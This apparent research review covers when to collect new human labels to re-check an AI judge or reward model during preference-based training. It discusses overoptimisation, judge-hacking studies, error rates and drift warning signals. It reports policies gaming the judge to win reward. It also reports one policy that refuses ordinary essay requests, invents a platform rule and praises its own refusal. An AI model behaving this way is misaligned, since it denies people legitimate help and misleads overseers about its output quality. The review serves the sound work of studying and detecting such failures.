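# When and Where to Collect New Human Labels to Check an AI Judge During Preference-Based Training

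## Human checks on an AI judge that supplies the training signal

Preference-based training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a language model towards outputs that people, or a substitute for them, rate as better. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so an AI judge supplies most of the ratings during training. The judge is a second model that scores each output or picks the better of two. Before training starts, developers usually measure how often the judge agrees with a set of human labels. But training changes the model's outputs, so a judge that agreed with people on 85% of the early answers may agree far less often on later ones. This drop will not show up in the judge's own scores, so people have to label some of the later answers to detect it.

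### The training loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as three steps that developers repeat. First, developers sample outputs from the model and ask people for feedback, often a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Then they fit a reward model, which predicts that feedback with a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make outputs with high predicted scores more probable. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to possible actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model being trained, the situation is the prompt, and the action is the whole response.

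In the experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for instance, the policy wrote eight responses to every query and a language model scored them. The algorithm then made responses that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The next round of responses was sampled from the updated policy. People take part only in the first of Casper's steps, so unless developers repeat that step, the judge ends up scoring outputs unlike any that a human has checked.

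### Reward models and prompted judges

An AI judge comes in two main forms. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, and

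P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

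The other form is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions on how to rate. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave Google's PaLM 2 model a text and two candidate summaries, and measured the probabilities that it would answer "1" or "2". The order of the candidates biased the answer, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. In most of their experiments, they used these judgments to train a reward model. In a second setup, they used the prompted model directly, without a reward model. It rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

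A prompted judge needs no training data, while a reward model with enough data from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run, according to *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026). On seven benchmarks of human preference and correctness, the best reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) averaged 88.6, against 86.0 for an ensemble of prompted judges. These benchmarks use fixed collections of answers, though, so the results may not carry over to training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model had beaten its prompted judges on one such benchmark, but training on the reward model's scores produced significantly worse fine-tuned models, so the project went back to the prompted judge. This was an early experiment, reported in one sentence without figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

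### Accuracy and the two error rates

The judge's accuracy is how often its verdict matches the human one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues measured 78.0% for their best prompt on summaries, and noted that people rating the same kind of data agree with one another 73–77% of the time. They kept only the pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, which probably makes the judge look better in that comparison. The same style of prompt reached 67.8% on helpfulness and 70.1% on harmlessness, so a judge's accuracy depends on the outputs it is judging.

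When the verdict is "good" or "bad", a single figure hides too much. The true-positive rate is the probability that the judge accepts an output that people call good. The false-positive rate is the probability that it accepts one that people call bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why the share of outputs that a judge accepts is a biased measure of quality. If q is the true share of good outputs, then on average

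share accepted = (true-positive rate × q) + (false-positive rate × (1 − q)).

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and half of the policy's outputs are good. The judge then accepts 55% of all outputs, and its accuracy is 85%. After some training, it accepts 75%. If its error rates haven't changed, the share of good outputs has risen from 50% to about 79%, and the training is working. But the judge would also accept 75% if the share of good outputs were still 50% and its false-positive rate had risen from 20% to 60% because the policy had found a kind of bad answer that the judge accepts. Its accuracy would then be 65%. The overall acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so only labels from outside the judge can distinguish them.

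That outside label is the gold label, the verdict an experiment treats as the truth. It may be a human judgement, a known correct answer or the score of a much larger reward model. Researchers often use the last two because they are cheap, but the results then leave out the errors that people make. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. If annotators are wrong in this way, the measured error rates describe agreement with the annotators rather than correctness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works this out formally.

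### Why the first check goes out of date

The calibration set is the human-labelled outputs on which developers first measure the judge. It need not be large. In one case that Lee, Zeng and colleagues work through, about 200 labels were enough to estimate the share of good outputs with an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That interval accounts for chance in which outputs were sampled, but not for a change in the kind of output. *How to Correctly Report* covers model evaluation in general, and a related paper, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), says that anyone who shares one calibration set across several models should justify it. A policy before and after heavy training counts as two models for this purpose, so reusing its calibration set needs the same justification.

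On-policy outputs are those sampled from the current policy. The usual measure of how far they have moved from earlier outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples responses from the current policy, takes the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier policy, and averages the results. The KL divergence is measured in nats, and zero means the two policies are the same. At 5 nats per response, a typical response (by geometric average) is about 150 times more probable under the current policy than under the earlier one.

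Many training recipes subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, and Lambert describes researchers as working out how to spend a "KL budget". The aim is to avoid overoptimisation, when the judge's score keeps rising while quality measured by the gold label stalls or falls. But the divergence doesn't show what has changed. It can be large because the policy has adopted a new layout that doesn't make the judge less accurate, or small even though the policy has moved towards a style of wrong answer that the judge nearly always passes.

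Lee, Phatale and colleagues say reward models go "stale" because their training data came from the initial policy. They offer the prompted judge as a remedy, since it has no such training data. But a prompted judge also has a calibration set, which can go stale just as easily. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against frozen prompted judges. The judges accepted more and more answers while the policies' true accuracy stayed flat or fell. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern in three of five runs with a different policy.

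### What new human labels are for

The simplest use of new human labels is to measure the judge again, which is called a re-audit. People label a random sample of the current policy's outputs, and developers recompute the judge's two error rates. The training run doesn't change unless someone acts on the result. Fifty labels would usually be enough to notice a drop from 85% to 65%, but noticing a drop from 85% to 80% takes several hundred.

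The second use is to correct the judge's verdicts statistically without changing the judge. Developers can estimate the share of outputs that are actually good from the share the judge accepts and its current error rates. This helps them monitor the run, but it may not affect the policy. Wang's recipe, for example, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score before the update, so a correction that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. To change what the policy learns, a correction has to treat some outputs differently from others, for instance by combining the judge's verdict with a human verdict on the same output.

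Or developers can retrain the judge. For a reward model, this means adding the new comparisons to its data and fitting it again, which Lee, Phatale and colleagues call time-consuming. For a prompted judge, it may mean new instructions or a different model. Either way, the old error rates describe only the previous judge, and the labels used for retraining cannot fairly measure the new one because they helped shape it. A team that wants to both retrain and test the judge needs to keep some labels out of retraining.

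These uses conflict, which makes it hard to decide when to label, which outputs to label and how many. If the team labels too early, it only confirms what it already knew, but by the time it collects late labels, the policy has already learned from bad verdicts. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's error rate, but most of its labels go to outputs the judge handles well. For retraining, Casper and colleagues would like data that resemble what the model will encounter in use, with extra weight on examples that are difficult for the reward model. A sample chosen that way overstates the judge's error rate unless the team corrects for the selection. With a fixed budget, collecting more labels in one round also leaves fewer for the next.

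### A stale estimate at work

To combine a judge verdict with one human verdict on the same output, the standard rule gives each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right, and adds up the weights on each side. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves that this rule is optimal when good and bad outputs are equally common and the voters' errors are independent given the true answer. For two-way choices, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) links the weight to the Bradley-Terry model, where it is the score lead that corresponds to a win probability of p. The rule's optimality also depends on p being the voter's true competence, a condition that *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states and that is easy to overlook.

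The judge scored 85% on its calibration set, so its weight is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Its accuracy on the policy's current outputs is 65%, so its weight should be ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, and its vote counts 2.8 times as much as it should.

Suppose a human annotator is right 80% of the time, which gives a weight of 1.39. The judge's stale weight of 1.73 is larger, so the judge decides every disagreement between the two. The stale weights imply that the judge is right in 59% of those disagreements, but it is right in only 32%. The combined verdict is therefore right 65% of the time, which is worse than the annotator alone. With three such annotators, the judge can still overturn a two-to-one human majority. At its correct weight of 0.62, the judge could not overrule a single annotator or a two-to-one majority.

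More labels from the same early outputs would not help. Li's estimator shrinks the weight a little when the calibration set is small, so 170 correct verdicts out of 200 give a weight of 1.71. With 1,700 out of 2,000, the weight would rise to 1.73, which is slightly further from the truth but would appear more certain.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how much less reliable each kind of verdict has become. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) weights each judge by its separate rates on good and bad outputs, so "accept" and "reject" carry different weights. In the earlier case, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 20% to 60% while it still accepted 90% of good outputs. The weight of an "accept" should then fall from 1.50 to 0.41, and the weight of a "reject" only from 2.08 to 1.39. A team using the old figures would give rejections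 1.5 times the weight they should have, and acceptances, which the policy has learned to elicit, 3.7 times.

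## How a judge's accuracy changes when a policy is trained against it

The example above, in which a judge's false-positive rate rose from 20% to 60%, was invented, but real training runs have produced larger rises. Researchers have studied the problem either by tracking the gold score of the outputs as training pushes up the judge's score, or by counting how many of the judge's verdicts on current outputs are wrong. The first approach is older and gives the standard picture of overoptimisation.

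### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation carefully takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labels. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this gold model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of those pairs, and optimised policies against these smaller judges. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller judge's own score kept rising.

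They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

For best-of-n sampling, where one draws n responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it was

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves and β how strongly overoptimisation drags it back down. Setting the slope of the first curve to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to nothing at d = e^(α/β), which is e times as far out. Since the KL divergence is the square of d, a policy that has moved about 7.4 times as far in KL as it had at its peak is, according to the formula, no better than the untrained one. (The formula fails close to the starting point, where it has an infinite slope.)

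Judge size mattered a lot. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every judge, but β was smaller for larger judges, so a policy could go further before its gold score peaked. More labels helped too, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered much less, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reward acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

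"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence from the original policy than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 6 nats. A KL limit that works for one training method may therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that have no separate judge, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to such methods with half the error of a quadratic, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the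 judge as given, without considering how far from the initial policy its preference data reached. That matters for re-auditing, because a judge retrained on outputs from later in the run may well have a different curve. These curves all show the outputs getting worse, but none gives the judge's error rate.

### Counting the wrong answers that a judge accepts

Wang's study counts them. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems before training. GSM8K is a collection of school math word problems with known answers, so gold labels needed no extra annotation. Wang trained the policies against eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations and 42 runs. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer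 was right. The reward was the judge's confidence in "Yes", rescaled using early outputs. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps, with 64 solutions per step.

All the judges accepted some wrong answers before training began, which makes their raw false-positive rates hard to compare. Wang's measure, the fooled fraction, allows for this:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate, and FPR₀ is its rate at step 0. When h is 0, the false-positive rate has not changed, and when h is 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer. The judge accepts an answer if it scores the answer above a threshold fixed before training, at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. The onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.3 and stays at or above it for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101–150.

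For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at step 0. The onset threshold is 26.5% + 0.3 × 73.5%, or about 49%, and the acceptance rate reached it around step 17. In steps 101–150, the judge accepted 86% of wrong answers.

The table gives all 12 combinations from Wang's study. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

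| Judge (parameters) | Policy | AUC at step 0 | Wrong answers accepted, step 0 | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Mean onset (step) | Plateau of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 17 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 17 | 0.85 |
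| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 19 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 23 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 49 | 0.37 |

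The judge that was best at step 0 still accepted about half of all wrong answers by the end. Judges with a higher initial AUC had lower plateaus (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is wide because there are only 12 combinations. The correlation between AUC and onset is 0.51, and its interval includes zero. A judge's score on the calibration set therefore gives some idea of how bad the judge will get, but much less of when. Knowing a judge's size doesn't replace testing it either, since three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

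When the 0.5B policy was trained against the 3B Qwen judge, the share of its answers to the held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% at step 0 to 91% at step 150. Over the same steps, the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, at most 76% of its verdicts could be right at step 0 and at most 34% at step 150.

Wang's control runs only partly support blaming the judges for the policies' failure to improve. With the known answers as the reward, the same recipe raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its flat accuracy under the judges came from their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so it may learn too little in 150 steps to show an improvement. This doesn't affect the figures for the judges' errors, which compare their verdicts with the known answers.

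The accepted wrong answers look like ordinary attempts. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the question is how many they drew altogether. At step 57, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge accepted this answer with a score of 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang sampled, the first error was usually a wrong plan (127 answers), an arithmetic slip (54) or a misread quantity (28). A single language model assigned these categories, so the counts are approximate. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so padding does not explain why they were accepted.

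The study is limited to one task, very small policies and judges that answer in a single word without reasoning first. Training used no KL penalty, which would have slowed changes in the policy, and no human labelled anything for the training or the main results. Each combination had only two to four runs. The onset steps in particular may be quite different for a large model on open-ended tasks.

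### Reward models with and without new gold labels

Wang's judges stayed fixed, while *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared a fixed reward model with one that received new gold labels throughout training. It measured accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs from the current policy that the reward model ranked the same way as the gold label.

Most of the tasks are artificial, and a program supplies the gold labels. In Word Collector, the policy gets a point for each word from a list of 30 that it fits into a short text. Unique Nouns counts different nouns. Contrastive Distillation rewards text that a larger model finds likely and a smaller one finds unlikely, and a mathematics task scores each step of a calculation. In the more realistic chat experiments, GPT-4 or Eurus, a strong existing reward model, supplies the gold labels.

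The fixed reward model had a large calibration set of 50,000 labelled pairs from the start of training, but its accuracy on the policy's current outputs still fell on most tasks as training continued. The drop was largest on Word Collector and mathematics, and at some points accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance.

D2PO updates the reward model as follows:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy. The reward model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step towards it. Singhal and colleagues call these cheap verdicts silver labels.
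2. Put the pair in a pool and repeat until the next labelling round.
3. From the pool, select the pairs on which the reward model's two scores are closest, and get gold labels for them.
4. Train the reward model on the gold labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. Train the policy on them as well.
5. Empty the pool and go back to step 1.

With N policy samples in total and T rounds of labelling, a round comes every N/T samples. With a total budget of P gold labels, each round gets P/T of them. The settings varied a great deal between tasks:

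| Task in Singhal and colleagues' experiments | Pairs between rounds | Gold labels per round | Gold labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | 32 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Unique Nouns | 64 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 160 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Mathematics | 160 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Chat, GPT-4 labels | 1,280 | 100 | 500 |
| Chat, Eurus labels | 160 | 10 | 3,000 |

These totals leave out the 1,600 labelled pairs used to initialise the models. In nearly every case the policy trained on 13 to 16 machine-labelled pairs for each gold label (32 for Contrastive Distillation). With these updates, the reward model's accuracy did not decay on the artificial tasks and improved on some, even though it used far fewer labels than the fixed model. In the Eurus experiment, the updated model was better than the fixed one early in training, but by a smaller margin.

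A reward model's accuracy can hold steady and still be low. In a separate small test, Singhal and colleagues gave reward models 5 or 50 new gold pairs from an early part of training and tested them on outputs from slightly later. Accuracy rose from 53% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation with 5 new pairs, and from 48% to 56% on Unique Nouns. This suggests that a few current labels can help, but these judges were still only slightly better than chance. D2PO also selects its gold labels for retraining, so a team that wants to know the error rate would still need a separate random sample. Singhal and colleagues found that random selection trained the policy about as well on most tasks, so collecting that sample might take little away from training.

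### When the gold judge is fooled too

The studies above rely on a gold label that the policy can't corrupt, such as a known answer. Chat and writing tasks have no known answer, so a stronger model usually supplies the label instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this substitution can go wrong.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Its scores were used to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which scored directly while others reasoned first. Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The main comparison used no human labels.

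Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended with severe overoptimisation. The policy's reward approached the maximum while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges delayed this and allowed a higher peak gold score, consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings, but they didn't prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge a detailed marking scheme for each prompt prevented it.

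Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set poorly predicted which judges would remain reliable when a policy was trained against them. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more closely (87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (85.9). But the gold judge's score collapsed for the policy trained against the larger judge and kept improving for the policy trained against the smaller one. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, trained without the gold judge's written reasoning, scored 85.1 on agreement, only 0.8 points lower than the first, yet policies trained against it were overoptimised in the same way as with non-reasoning judges.

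The gold judge's scores for policies trained against the reasoning judges rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues had to read the Llama policy's outputs to discover that it was refusing ordinary requests, because the scores alone looked like success. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it claimed that a platform rule prohibited writing essays, invented the text of that rule, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. All of the about 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The gold judge still gave high scores after they rewrote its instructions to target the strategy. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of a standard Google model about 90% of the time on a public benchmark.

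The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so they probably shared its weaknesses, and a policy that learned to fool one would fool the other. A person who asked for an essay and got a refusal would have noticed the problem immediately. This is a strong reason to use people rather than a bigger model in at least some re-audits, even though the model is far cheaper.

### Two causes of the decay

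A frozen judge's scoring rule never changes, so its accuracy falls because the outputs change. That can happen for two quite different reasons.

The policy may drift, uninfluenced by the judge's mistakes, toward outputs that the judge was always bad at judging, such as longer answers, better answers, or answers to harder problems. Alternatively, the policy may exploit the judge. Whenever the judge rewards a bad answer, training makes similar answers more probable, so the judge's mistakes determine how the policy changes.

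Both can produce the invented example from earlier. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of clumsy wrong answers and 70% of fluent ones. If one wrong answer in six is fluent, the judge's false-positive rate is 20%. If five in six are fluent, it is 60%, even though the judge still accepts each kind at the same rate. The policy might write more fluently because it is getting better at writing, or because fluent wrong answers earn more reward.

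Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, come closest to measuring drift by itself, because they trained no policy against the judge. They fine-tuned three judges on answers from older, weaker language models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, labeled using the known solution. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge did worse on the newer models' answers, whichever of the three training methods was used.

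Part of that drop may be unrelated to the age of the models. A question stayed in the data only if the model had answered it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once in 20 attempts. This removes easy questions for strong models and hard questions for weak ones, so the two test sets differ in difficulty. A second comparison in the study avoids this problem by testing all the judges on the newer models' answers. Judges trained on newer answers always beat judges trained on older ones, by up to 7.6 percentage points. For two of the three judges, continuing to train the old version on new answers worked nearly as well as training from scratch. Singh and colleagues also found that the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, so new prompts can cause drift even when the policy hasn't changed.

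A gap of a few points is small compared with the collapse in Wang's runs. The two studies measure different things with different judges, so one can't subtract one figure from the other, but exploitation looks like the larger part of the problem when a policy trains directly against the judge. Several details in Wang's data support this. The false-positive rate also rose on a fixed set of 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong at step 0, so a change in which problems the policies got wrong can't explain the rise. The judges also accepted this sort of answer from the beginning. At step 0, the 0.5B policy wrote two wrong solutions to a problem about the populations of three cities, and the 3B Qwen judge rejected one and accepted the other with a score of 0.32. At step 22, the policy's wrong solution to the same problem scored 0.68.

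Wang tested whether these mistakes are specific to one judge by taking wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen judge and giving them to a 3B Llama judge that had played no part in the training. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 judges carried over in part, with fractions from 0.07 to 0.36. So a second judge would catch some of the exploitation, but perhaps less as the main judge gets better.

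Gao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for thinking that random error can't be the whole story. Suppose the judge's score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. The expected gold score of an output that the judge scores at s is then

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the judge's noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, each extra point from the judge brings 0.8 points of gold score on average. Optimising against such a judge raises the gold score more slowly than the judge's score, but never lowers it. The gold score did fall in the experiments, so the judge's errors must have had more structure than this kind of noise.

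If the policy is only drifting, new labels on current outputs should stay accurate while the outputs remain similar. If the policy is exploiting the judge, a retrained judge will have new weaknesses for the policy to find. A re-audit can hint at which is happening, because exploitation should raise the false-positive rate in particular, while drift can raise both false positives and false negatives. A cleaner test is to train a second policy on gold labels and see how the same frozen judge scores its wrong answers. Wang's control runs logged the judge's scores, so this test is possible for school mathematics, but it would be expensive for tasks that need human labels.

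### What the onset times imply for the first re-audit

In all 12 of Wang's combinations, the mean onset came before step 50 of a run of at least 150 steps. A team that first re-audited a third of the way through would have found the judge already accepting far more wrong answers than its calibration suggested. With the weakest judges, even step 15 would have been too late. A first re-audit at around step 10, after 640 training solutions, would have come before the mean onset in every combination.

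Step counts don't transfer well between setups because they depend on the learning rate and the number of outputs per step. KL divergence is a better measure within one training method, but no single KL limit applies to every setup. The 0.5B policy reached onset against the 3B Qwen judge at 5.0 to 7.3 nats. The 1.5B policy reached it against the 7B judge at 13.5 to 15.8 nats, though Wang has KL figures for only two of its four runs. Without better evidence, a team using a similar recipe could reasonably start by re-auditing before 5 nats. Warning signals computed during training could justify an earlier audit.

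Rising accuracy on the training outputs is not a good reason to postpone collecting new human labels. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the policy's sampled answers became more accurate early in training. Where Wang checked, this was mostly because the samples moved closer to the answers that were already most likely under the policy, not because the policy had learned more mathematics. In 33 of the 42 runs, the judge began to fail before the period in which sampled accuracy was highest, so a team watching that accuracy would have seen it improve while the judge was failing.

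The first re-audit can be small. At onset, the share of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers that the 3B Qwen judge accepted rose from 26.5% to about 49%. A sample of about 30 wrong answers is enough to detect this change 80% of the time, if the initial rate is known accurately and the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Roughly three-quarters of that policy's early training answers were wrong, so people would need to label about 40 outputs. For the 1.5B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy, where the initial rate was 56%, the same calculation gives about 80 wrong answers, which would probably require labeling twice as many outputs.

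Passing an early check doesn't show that a judge will stay accurate for the rest of the run. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found took hold only after several hundred steps of apparently normal training, so a human re-audit at step 100 would probably have found nothing wrong.

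## Detecting that an old calibration no longer applies

A re-audit takes human time, so teams want an easy way to tell when one is due. A training run already produces the policy's outputs and the judge's scores, and researchers have built several warning signals from them. These signals can show that the outputs have changed, but not whether the judge still agrees with people about them.

### Signals that need no new labels

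The KL divergence from the calibration policy (the policy whose outputs people labelled) is the easiest signal to compute. In Wang's study, the KL at onset differed widely between judges but was similar for the two policies trained under the same 7B Qwen judge. The larger policy's KL was about 9% higher, with an interval from 37% lower to 90% higher. A limit measured once for a particular judge might therefore carry over to another policy, but the wide interval makes this uncertain.

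KL is also an average over responses, so it can hide a rare change. If a policy answers 95% of prompts as before and has a KL of 20 nats on the other 5%, its average KL is only 1 nat.

The team can also train a classifier to tell calibration outputs from current ones. It mixes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 200 test outputs, it would get 113 or more right by chance less than 5% of the time, so that is a reasonable alarm threshold.

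Any change can trigger this alarm, including a harmless one. In one of Wang's combinations, the policy stopped putting a marker before its final answer. Between 73% and 95% of its answers had the marker in steps 1–50, and at most 2% had it in steps 51–100. A classifier would have detected this easily, but the judge's mean onset was at step 18, long before the marker disappeared.

Experiments on image classifiers also show that a visible change in the inputs is not always a harmful one. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean pictures of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Only moving the digit within the picture consistently raised the error rate beyond their 10% tolerance, though to a person this is arguably the mildest distortion they tried.

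#### Disagreement among reward models

A team can also train several reward models on the same data and track how often they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five separate fine-tuning runs from each. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on held-out preference data. For summaries, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

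Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies and, every 2,000 steps, had pairs of reward models rank five responses to each prompt. The rankings agreed less and less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the two models came from different pretraining runs. This drop in agreement could serve as a warning signal, but Eisenstein and colleagues used it to study reward models and set no alarm threshold. Any threshold would have to allow for disagreement that was there from the start, because two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time even when choosing among 16 responses from the initial policy.

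Disagreement is a poor guide to error, though. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving (2022) found the uncertainty of an ensemble of language reward models to be only weakly related to the models' mistakes. They attributed this partly to the models all starting from the same pretrained model.

Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles, but all the members still made some of the same mistakes. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. When every member gives a bad answer a high score, there is no disagreement to measure. Ensembles have worked better as part of the reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, reduced overoptimisation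 in reinforcement learning. Eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

#### Changes in the judge's scores

A drop in the judge's own confidence might be a sign that an old calibration no longer applies. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier's confidence to predict its accuracy on new data. Suppose a judge was right on 85% of its calibration set. The method finds the confidence level below which 15% of those verdicts fall. If 25% of the judge's verdicts on new outputs fall below that level, the method predicts 75% accuracy. On image and text benchmarks, its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

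Training against the judge breaks this method. Wang's policies earned more reward the more confident the judge was in "Yes", so they learned to write responses that the judge accepted confidently. If only 5% of the judge's verdicts now fell below the old confidence level, the method would predict 95% accuracy, even if the judge had become much less accurate.

The share of outputs that the judge accepts was a better warning sign in Wang's runs. It rose by 11 to 38 points on the held-out problems in the 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, and this rise had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in the judge's false-positive rate on training answers. But these policies learned almost no mathematics, so most of the extra acceptances had to be wrong answers. A policy that was really improving would also raise the acceptance rate, so an alarm based on that rate would go off during successful training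 too.

#### Outliers inside a reward model

Before a reward model gives its score, it turns each output into a long list of numbers. InfoRM is a type of reward model whose training penalises any information in that list that doesn't help to predict human preferences. *InfoRM* (2024) reports that overoptimised outputs lie far from the initial policy's outputs in this compressed space, and proposes an index of how far:

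1. Group the current policy's outputs into clusters.
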